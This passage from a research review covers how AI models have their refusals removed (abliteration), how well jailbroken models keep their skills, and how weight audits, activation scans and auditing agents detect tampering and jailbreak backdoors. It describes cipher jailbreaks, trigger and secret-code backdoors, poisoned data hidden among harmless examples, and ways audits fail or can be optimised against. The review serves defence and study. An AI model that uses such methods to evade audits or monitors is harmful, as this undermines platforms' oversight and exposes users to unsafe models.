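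Fafuła compared two models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with one publisher's abliterated versions of them. All four models received the same analysts' reports, debate transcripts and instructions, and each made every decision five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. The table shows how each abliterated model differed from its original, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

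| Measurement | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
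| Share of predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The shift towards optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data, and treated the 18 weeks, rather than the thousands of decisions, as independent observations when calculating the intervals. A rising market can't explain the shift, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market and the gap also appeared in weeks when prices fell. The other results are more tentative. A prediction about very low confidence failed because all four models almost never expressed it, and Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run.

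The edited models could still do the task. Every answer had the required format, and the two Qwen models did equally well on every instruction-following check. The abliterated Gemma was somewhat less specific about what would change its mind, giving a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the original. These checks cover only the task itself, not general knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have kept their MMLU scores. It also covers only one task, in Polish, and one publisher's edits. It didn't include a harmless edit of similar size for comparison, so it can't show whether the optimism came from removing refusals or from changing the weights at all.

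### Could such side effects reveal an attack?

A defender with a reference model could run the same harmless tests on a suspect checkpoint and look for these shifts. A drop in needless refusals is the most promising sign, since they fell significantly in all but one of Young's edited models, and in that one the edit had failed to remove refusals. However, developers also train models to refuse fewer harmless requests, so a harmless update could produce the same drop. Young did not test harmless updates, which leaves the false positive rate unknown.

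The distance between whole answers may also reveal changes that exams miss. Four of the publicly posted models that Young tested refused less often than Young's best version of the same model and kept nearly all their ability. However, their distances ranged from 0.085 to 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's best versions. Harmless changes can also affect this measure. For one small model, saving some of the weights in a less precise number format altered the probabilities.

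Shifts in decisions are harder to use. Optimism rose in both of Fafuła's pairs, but confidence moved in opposite directions, so a detector couldn't rely on one fixed pattern. Technical faults can also look like side effects. Fafuła discarded a full run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions, and an earlier pilot study produced a false finding because the two models had been compressed differently. A platform comparing uploads this way would have to rule out such faults before attributing a shift to an attack.

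Kaplan's experiments include a comparison with harmless training data, which the other two studies lack. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the shift was far larger than after training on correct advice. It would not have shown up in an overall score across all the questions, because only some kinds of behaviour changed.

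One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same whether it was trained on correct advice or on data that was as much as three-quarters harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Defenders looking for side effects should therefore test a model with reasoning on and off.

None of these signals would reveal a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger. They could plausibly detect abliterated models, but none of these studies measured both a detection rate and a false positive rate, as Hurtado did for checkpoints.

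## How much skill does a model keep while it is jailbroken?

Researchers have to test a model under a jailbreak to find out how good its answers are while jailbroken. In 2025, researchers found that some jailbreaks made a model's answers much worse. For the most capable models tested since, the average drop in quality is small.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, introduced the term and gave this formula for it:

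jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy on successfully jailbroken prompts) / baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy is the model's score when it has no reason to refuse. A jailbreak succeeds on a prompt if the model gives any answer, even a wrong one, instead of refusing.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a baseline of 80%. Its developers then train it to refuse these questions, and an attacker jailbreaks it. The model still refuses 400 questions, but it answers the other 600 and gets 420 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 420/600, or 70%, so the tax is (80 − 70)/80, or 12.5%. Counting refusals as wrong answers would lower the accuracy to 42% and raise the tax to 47.5%, but it would combine poor answers and failed attacks in one figure. Leaving refusals out can make the tax too low, though, if the model mostly refuses the hard questions, because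 the ones it answers are then easier than average.

### Why researchers use harmless questions

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a language model acting as judge may not know either. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated methods on the simpler question of whether a jailbreak succeeded, and reports that their agreement with human labels varies substantially. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used methods based on GPT-4 overestimate the attack success rate by an average of 27%.

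There is also no baseline for a harmful question, because the untampered model refuses to answer it. Nikolić and colleagues solved both problems by using harmless questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics, and making models refuse them first. They did this in three ways:

- They wrote a system prompt that told the model not to answer questions on the topic.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals.
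- They reworded math problems to mention topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse.

Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the math problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

Adding refusals could itself have made the models worse, so the researchers tested the models on other subjects. A small Llama model scored 83.6% on part of MMLU before it learned to refuse math and 84.6% afterwards. Rewording a problem could also make it harder, so the researchers wrote a harmless second version of each reworded problem, about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version.

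### What the 2025 study found

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. Some reduced the model's accuracy by almost nothing, while the most damaging removed 92% of its accuracy on math problems. Attacks that succeeded about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so the attack success rate was a poor guide to how useful the answers were.

The researchers also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and concluded that more capable models did not have a lower jailbreak tax. Later results on stronger models contradict this as a general rule. The comparison may have been unlikely to show a trend in math because the two larger models had nearly the same baseline accuracy on GSM8K (93.9% and 95.1%).

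Some jailbreaks still caused large losses of skill in early 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's skill above chance. Cunningham and colleagues took the difference between the two attacks as a warning that attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

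### More capable Claude models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger test in May 2026, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They tested Opus 4.6 again at its maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used a cipher.

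The five multiple-choice benchmarks covered biology and related science. WMDP Bio tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the others include questions about laboratory protocols, virology and DNA cloning. For the baseline and for every combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Unlike the 2025 study, they calculated accuracy over the whole benchmark, so a question that the model refused or couldn't read counted as wrong.

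On average across five benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its baseline accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The table shows this average and the results for two of the benchmarks. The losses are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Loss on GPQA Diamond | Loss on WMDP Bio | Average loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
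| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 33.0% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 23.7% | 10.0% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17.5% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

At maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat the normal Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark, so an attacker who jailbreaks the strongest model gets better answers than an ordinary user of a slightly older one.

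Most of the strongest model's 7.7% average loss comes from the cloning benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Without that benchmark, its average loss would be about 3.5%. All the baseline scores on the cloning benchmark are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions, each worth about 3 percentage points. The 7.7% average is therefore less precise than it appears.

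The loss of accuracy also varies widely between attacks, so an attacker can choose one with a loss well below the average. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack tested, meaning the one that most often got past Anthropic's deployed filters.

### When the loss is larger

Differences in how well the models decoded the questions explain part of the trend. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and whether the model had decoded the question. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A model that never understands the question fails whether it is easy or hard, which is consistent with Haiku 4.5 losing 30% to 40% on every benchmark.

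For models that can read the question, the loss in accuracy seems to depend on how much reasoning the question requires. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needed by comparing normal accuracy with and without reasoning first. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. For the three most capable models, losses were generally larger on benchmarks that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because there were only five benchmarks, which also differed in subject and question length.

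Losses also rose with the amount of text a jailbreak added to the prompt, with a correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unusual it is, had no significant relationship with the loss. This is bad for defenders, because the attacks that preserve the most skill tend to add the least text.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on tasks that take many steps. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The agent normally scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, with individual reductions ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the same model's reduction was 8% to 15%. Because the attacks were designed for single questions and the agent followed the ciphers only part of the time, the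 researchers expect that a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability.

### What the study leaves open

All the models in the study come from one developer, and most of the jailbreaks do not get past the filters that Anthropic now uses. Attacks that work in practice may therefore reduce a model's skill by a different amount, on average, than the jailbreaks in the study.

A jailbroken model might also answer a dangerous request less fully than its exam scores suggest. Choosing the right option is easier than writing a complete laboratory procedure, and in half of the ten phrasings the options came in a separate message in plain text. Zhu and colleagues did not first train the models to refuse the questions, so they measured how much a jailbreak's wording interferes with a task the model is willing to do. They assume that the result carries over to tasks it would refuse.

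Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on another developer's frontier models. The closest check, *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), covers two much smaller models. It reports scores for adapted versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without one type of jailbreak. The average loss was about 7% for the full Llama 2 model and 1.5% for the full Llama 3 model. Most of the Llama 2 loss came from one set of easy science questions, on which its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 57.2%. The newer model lost less, which fits the Claude results, but two models and one attack are too few to establish a trend.

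The loss of skill also varies when an attacker alters the weights. If the alteration needs no trigger, the attacker and ordinary users get their answers from the same altered model, so an ordinary benchmark gives a reasonable estimate of the skill available to both. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three kinds of alteration in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three made the models highly compliant with harmful requests, but the change in average accuracy on five general benchmarks ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 18. Abliteration changed average accuracy by less than 1 point in both models.

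Models altered by one of the other methods scored well on exams but claimed to have done things they had no means of doing, and invented facts about things that don't exist. A defender could test for this behaviour, but Kabir and Tiganj found that further training greatly reduced it while the models stayed unsafe, so its absence is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Poor answers are becoming a weaker warning

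When jailbreaks badly damaged a model's answers, the damage helped defenders because garbled or foolish replies were a sign that something was wrong and were less useful to the attacker.

Wrong answers on GPQA Diamond are a weaker sign of a jailbreak for Opus 4.6 than for Haiku 4.5. A monitor that had the answer key and flagged every wrong answer would flag 61% of Haiku 4.5's jailbroken answers and 35% of its normal ones, for an AUROC of 0.63 if ties count as half. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, it would flag 13% and 8%, for an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A real monitor has no answer key and would do worse if it relied on correctness alone. Text in a strange format can still reveal an attack, but a monitor has to recognise the format itself, since a capable model may answer correctly in it.

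Developers judge a jailbreak's severity partly by how much skill the model loses. In tests of Anthropic's filters, Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. An attack that got past the filters but ruined the answer therefore did not count as a success. Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, in which a jailbreak scores lower if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. As jailbroken models keep more of their skill, more of the attacks that get past a filter will count as successes under the filter tests' rule, and more will score highly on the severity scale.

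Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop citing a loss of skill under jailbreak as evidence that a frontier model is safe to release, unless someone has measured that loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The task matters because, in their results, the same model lost little skill on exam questions but far more on longer agent tasks.

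## Can a model's weights show that its refusals were removed?

A platform that receives an open-weight checkpoint can compare its weights with the original model's instead of relying on the model's answers. What this comparison reveals depends on whether the two sets of weights should be identical.

### When the weights should be identical

Some uploads are supposed to be exact copies of a published model. A platform can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. There is no known practical way to change even a single bit of a file while keeping its hash.

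The platform also needs to know that the published hashes are genuine. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this. The developer lists a hash for every file, including the weights and settings, and digitally signs the list. If the check succeeds, the files came from the expected publisher and nobody has changed them since. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

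A failed hash check shows that a model's files differ from the signed ones, but not what the difference does. *BadEngram* (2026) reports a test in which a signed list of hashes exposed a tampered copy of a production model and identified the six altered blocks of weights. Passing the check doesn't show that a model is safe, because the check would miss a model that was already malicious when its developer signed it, a compromised signing system, or a change made after the check.

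Tampering with the weights after they are checked is a practical concern for large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, and warns that an attacker could alter the model between the check and its use. *SILK* (2026) also notes that checking a model when it loads doesn't guarantee that its weights stay unchanged while it runs.

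An operator can therefore recheck the weights in memory. The fixed-input test by Tahmasivand and colleagues works better with longer inputs. With a 200-token input, it caught 91% to 99.8% of random single-bit changes, depending on the model, and slowed answers by 1% to 7.7%. The changes it missed were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The test also caught every targeted jailbreak attack tried on one small Llama model.

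Exact checks are especially useful against attacks on memory. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) found in *PRISONBREAK* that models jailbroken this way lost little performance on benign tasks, and that in one of them the activations still pointed along the refusal direction about as strongly as in the clean model.

### When the platform expects changes

Most altered checkpoints on a sharing platform are openly described as new versions of a model, so their hashes will differ from the original's. Harmless processing also changes the hash. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) gives the examples of converting a model to another file format and quantising it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. A platform that sees a changed hash therefore still has to find out whether the edit removed the model's refusals.

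Testers can ask a model harmful questions to check whether its refusals were removed, but Messenger estimates that a standard set takes 30 to 60 minutes per model. Messenger also notes that someone could train a model to refuse the questions in a known test but answer other harmful ones.

The July 2026 audit by Hurtado compares the suspect checkpoint with a reference model, once based on activations and once based on weights, without using any answers.

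### The activation gap ratio

Hurtado starts with 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one that begins with the same verb and covers a similar topic. The pairing helps separate refusal from differences in subject or wording. Hurtado then runs these prompts through the reference model to get a refusal direction for each layer in the middle third of the network.

The audit then measures how far each model's activations lie along the reference model's refusal direction at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything. For each model,

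gap = average over the middle layers of (mean position of harmful prompts − mean position of harmless prompts)

and the two gaps give

activation gap ratio = gap in the suspect checkpoint / gap in the reference model

Suppose harmful prompts have a mean position of 12 in the reference model and harmless prompts have a mean position of 2, a gap of 10. In the suspect checkpoint, the mean positions are 5 and 3, a gap of 2, so the ratio is 2/10, or 0.2. A ratio near 1 means the suspect checkpoint still separates the two kinds of prompt as strongly as the reference does, and a ratio near 0 means it hardly separates them along this direction. Dividing by the reference's gap is necessary because typical activation size differs between model families.

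### The weight-energy share

The other signal requires no prompts. Hurtado subtracts the suspect checkpoint's weights from the reference model's, one matrix at a time, which leaves a matrix of changes. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Every pattern has a singular value that measures its strength, and the square of that value is its energy. The weight-energy share is the strongest pattern's share of the total:

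weight-energy share = (largest singular value)² / (sum of all the squared singular values)

If the singular values are 9, 1 and 1, the share is 81/(81 + 1 + 1) = 81/83, or about 0.98. Three equal singular values give a share of about 0.33. The audit averages the share over two matrices in each middle layer.

Abliteration tends to produce a high share because removing a single direction changes a matrix mainly along one pattern. Most of the harmless edits in Hurtado's collection had shares below 0.5. The idea comes from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which found that the strongest patterns in a fine-tuned model's weight changes correspond to newly acquired behaviours, and used those patterns to monitor models while they ran.

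### Combining the two signals

The ratio and the share vary by different amounts across models, so before adding them, Hurtado converts each to the number of standard deviations it lies from its average over a comparison group of checkpoints. Hurtado also reverses the sign of the ratio so that higher values of both measures are more suspicious.

For example, suppose the comparison group has an average ratio of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and an average share of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A checkpoint with a ratio of 0.2 and a share of 0.98 gets 1.0 for its ratio and 1.9 for its share, a total of 2.9. One with a ratio of 1.0 and a share of 0.3 gets −1.0 and −1.5, a total of −2.5.

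Hurtado tested the audit on public checkpoints of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and of Qwen models trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. A safety classifier confirmed that 57 of the checkpoints answered harmful requests. The 37 harmless edits were 26 fine-tuned models, 9 merges of several models and 2 models trained to follow instructions.

To see how well the audit works on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set the threshold using all model families but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each family. The last two columns of the table show the results.

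| Score | AUROC, all families | Detection rate, unseen families | False positive rate, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap ratio | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight-energy share | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The combined score's AUROC is 0.10 higher than the activation gap ratio's (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.18). It is also 0.04 higher than the weight-energy share's, though this advantage is less certain (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.09). On unseen families, however, adding the activation gap ratio raised the detection rate by 18 points without raising the false positive rate.

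### Why the signals complement each other

Checkpoints with a low ratio tend to have a high share, since removing refusals can cause both. But the correlation is only −0.41, so a checkpoint that looks normal on one signal often looks suspicious on the other.

The activation gap ratio measures a single direction, so it detects only part of an edit that removes refusals along several. It can also fail on reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse while reasoning, after the point where the audit reads the activations. In both cases, the edits in Hurtado's collection still changed the weights along a few strong patterns, so the weight-energy share detected them. The few altered models that the combined score missed were all ordinary abliterations.

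The weight-energy share has the opposite weakness, because it responds to any concentrated edit, whatever its effect. In one experiment, Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The share was 1.0, the highest possible value, but the model still refused harmful requests and its activation gap ratio was 0.99. When Hurtado removed the refusal direction itself, the ratio fell to about 0 and the model gave unsafe answers to 75% of harmful prompts. The activation gap ratio is therefore needed to link a suspicious weight change to refusals.

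With all families tested together, the combined score wrongly flagged a larger share of merges (2 of 9) than of fine-tuned models (3 of 26), but these numbers are too small to establish a real difference.

### What could make the audit fail

The sample is small, so the published rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate on unseen families runs from 3% to 22%.

The harmless group also contains no models trained to refuse more. Such safety-hardened models could raise the false positive rate, because hardening can also make concentrated changes to the weights. Hurtado hardened one abliterated model until it refused harmful requests again, and its weight-energy share was still 1.0. The earlier abliteration may account for some of that, so the experiment doesn't show how often the audit would flag a hardened model that was never abliterated.

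Newer editing methods may leave a weaker mark on the weights. Young reports that edits based on refusal directions change each matrix along one to six patterns, while the newer default method in one popular tool changes it along 50. Hurtado doesn't report testing that method, so the published detection rate may not apply to it.

How Hurtado labelled the checkpoints also limits the conclusions. Every altered model in the test had already given unsafe answers to harmful questions, so the results can't show that the audit finds altered models that answer such questions safely. The classifier also judged answers without the written reasoning, so it may have mislabelled some reasoning models.

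The audit depends above all on the reference model. It can still work if someone chooses the wrong reference by mistake. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the version from before instruction training, the weight-energy share fell from 1.0 to 0.77 but still revealed the edit. But if the reference has lost its refusals too, there is little difference to measure. Hurtado therefore recommends that platforms reject references supplied by the uploader and use an attested one, whose origin the platform can verify, for example through a hash signed by its publisher. Hurtado also showed, using a small Qwen model, that an owner can optimise a model to pass the audit.

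### An earlier scan that can work without a reference

Messenger's activation scan needs no reference because it measures whether a model separates harmful from harmless prompts at all. It takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a data-centre processor. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) announced the scan's open-source release in April 2026 and proposed using it to screen models when people upload or download them.

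The basic scan uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three topics: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests it should refuse. For each topic,

separation = (mean position of harmful prompts − mean position of harmless prompts) / typical spread within each group

If the means are 10 and 2 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. A model passes if its lowest separation is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and gets a critical rating if it is below 2. The table shows the separation on harmful content for six of the 14 models Messenger tested, and how often those six complied with 20 harmful requests.

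| Model | Separation | Rating | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
| The same, abliterated | 3.33 | Warning | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| The same, abliterated | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |

Nobody had tampered with Mistral 7B Instruct, a published model. Its low separation correctly indicates weak refusals, but the basic scan can't distinguish a model that lost its refusals from one that never had strong ones.

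The scores are also imprecise. Messenger held out each of the 14 models in turn, set the thresholds on the other 13, and classified 10 of the held-out models correctly. Because each separation depends on only 16 pairs of prompts, its 95% confidence interval is typically 3.4 units wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals include the pass mark of 3.5.

The abliterated Gemma model passed because the basic scan measures separation along whichever direction best divides the two groups in that model, and that may not be the direction that makes the model refuse. Messenger therefore added a reference check, which requires the model's direction to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original model's (1 means identical) and the separation to change by less than 20%.

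Messenger reports that this check catches the Gemma model, but the published figures are less clear. The similarity fell to 0.70 in some layers but averaged about 0.84. At the layer with the best separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation fell by about 15%, both within the limits.

The DarkIdol model passes both checks because its fine-tuning changed its behaviour but left the activations in the scanned layers largely unchanged. Comparing weights might work better here. In six Qwen models that Hurtado fine-tuned in ordinary ways, the weight-energy share stayed high even as the models became uncensored.

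Hurtado also ran Messenger's scan on the July collection. On unseen families, the basic scan detected 35% of the altered models at a false positive rate of 6%, and the reference check detected 42% at 20%. The combined audit did much better, detecting 90% at 11%, though Hurtado both developed it and ran the comparison. It probably did better because it measures both models along the reference's refusal direction, so a suspect checkpoint can't score well by separating the prompts along some other direction.

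### Distinguishing harmful training from safety training

The weight-energy share measures how concentrated a change is, but not whether it made the model more or less willing to refuse. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for fine-tuning in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They train copies of a trusted model on three kinds of data: compliance with harmful requests, refusals of such requests, and ordinary tasks. They average the weight changes from the first kind to get a harmful pattern, and combine the averages from the other two to get a non-harmful one.

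Their audit then finds the mixture of the two patterns that best matches the suspect checkpoint's weight change:

weight change ≈ *a* × harmful pattern + *b* × non-harmful pattern

The score is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so it is 0.75 if *a* is 3 and *b* is 1. It measures resemblance to harmful training, not the percentage of harmful examples in the data.

In the most informative test, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts, varying only whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. The audit distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.99. Across four test settings, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, while a method based on Zhong and Raghunathan's weight signal scored 0.57 to 0.66.

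The approach still needs a trusted original, and someone has to train a new set of examples for every base model, though four to eight per kind of data worked nearly as well as sixteen. The researchers also trained the test models themselves, so these results are weaker evidence about public uploads than Hurtado's.

*Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing weight changes across the components of each layer caught every tampered checkpoint, with no false positives, in a test that included 44 public checkpoints. Even if all 44 were harmless, this result would rule out only false positive rates above about 7%, by the rule of three.

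## Can tests before release uncover behaviour that needs a secret trigger?

A tester can uncover a jailbreak backdoor before release, but usually only after finding a clue to its trigger. The best place to look is the model's training data. Without that data, the tester must search the model itself, using methods that researchers have mostly not tried on jailbreak backdoors.

### Asking in the attacker's way

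Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour or ability that it doesn't show by default. To elicit a jailbreak backdoor, a tester has to ask harmful questions in the form that triggers it. In an example from Egler and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answers 4% of a benchmark's harmful questions when they are asked plainly and 57% when the tester adds the trigger.

By the rule of three, trying to guess a rare trigger is hopeless, but once testers have a good candidate, a few dozen questions can show whether it works. The hard part is therefore finding the candidate. A company that offers fine-tuning has an advantage in this search because a customer who plants a backdoor through its service has to upload the examples that teach it.

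### Why a filter on the training data isn't enough

Egler and colleagues tested the usual check on uploaded data by running OpenAI's moderation model on the data for their eight attacks. The model flagged nothing in most of the datasets.

The two datasets with the most flags contained examples from HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset. The moderation model flags 10.75% of HelpSteer. One of the two datasets was 99% HelpSteer examples and 1% attack examples, and none of the attack examples were flagged. A company that rejected every dataset with many flags would therefore have turned away a harmless customer and accepted most of the attackers.

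A better moderation model would not solve this problem, because the harm is in a pattern across many examples. Somebody has to examine the whole dataset and then check how training on it changed the model.

### An agent that investigates the fine-tuned model

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues gave this job to Claude Sonnet 4, working as an auditing agent. The agent could use up to six tools:

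- reading single training examples
- getting a summary of all the training data, written by a smaller model
- putting the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful test questions
- running that benchmark in an adapted form, for example with a suspected trigger added
- writing and running code, mostly to encode and decode text.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. Two attacks made the model comply under a particular system prompt, two when the request was in a secret code, and one when the prompt contained a trigger. Another hid its examples among harmless ones, and the last two used data on a seemingly unrelated subject to make the model harmful more broadly. The harmless fine-tunes covered general instructions, helpful answers, proteins and disease,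 the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching.

For each set of tools, the agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models. It ended every audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
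| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
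| The same, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

When the agent questioned the models without seeing the data, it did barely better than guessing because it had no basis for choosing its questions. With the data, it worked out a secret code from a few examples, then asked a harmful question in that code and decoded the answer. It also found trigger phrases and suspicious system prompts, and confirmed its suspicions by trying them on both models. The summary helped with the attack hidden in 1% of the data, which the agent would probably have missed by reading only a few examples.

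The backdoored model got some of the highest risk scores, but that result may overstate the agent's ability to detect backdoors. Egler and colleagues think that Claude's training data probably included descriptions of this kind of backdoor. The agent did worst on one of the broad attacks, whose training data consisted only of number sequences and revealed almost nothing about the attack's purpose.

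### Why more tools did not always help

With extra tools, the agent gave higher risk scores to the attacks, but also to some harmless models. If harmless fine-tuning has slightly weakened a model's refusals, an agent that can ask many tailored questions will find the weak spots. The Kashmiri model, for instance, sometimes failed to refuse, though its answers were unhelpful and not very coherent. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A skilled enough agent can even jailbreak a model that nobody has tampered with.

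In the last two rows of the table, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% rises from 4.2% without code to 56.2% with it. Code itself probably contributed little to this rise, because the detection rate depends heavily on how a few harmless audits score. Without code, at least one harmless audit scored as high as any attack, so the detection rate with no false positives is zero. At a false positive rate of 5%, adding code makes almost no difference to the detection rate, and the AUROC stays the same.

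The results at a 1% false-alarm rate are based on one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. But they weren't independent, because they covered only five harmless models. A new customer's harmless data might cause false alarms far more often.

Repeating the audit looks more promising than adding tools. In another experiment, ten agents audited each model using only the data and questions, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. Together they caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single-agent audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a company could afford ten audits.

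The choice of auditing model also matters. Given the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 20.3% Claude detected. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely gave harmless models high scores, but it couldn't elicit the attacks.

### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

A platform that receives a finished checkpoint usually doesn't have the training data, but language models memorise parts of that data and sometimes repeat them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that uses this memorisation to search for triggers. The scanner needs the model's files but no reference model, and it works in four steps.

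First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Backdoored models often respond with whole training examples, including the trigger. Second, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the text fragments that recur within the largest group.

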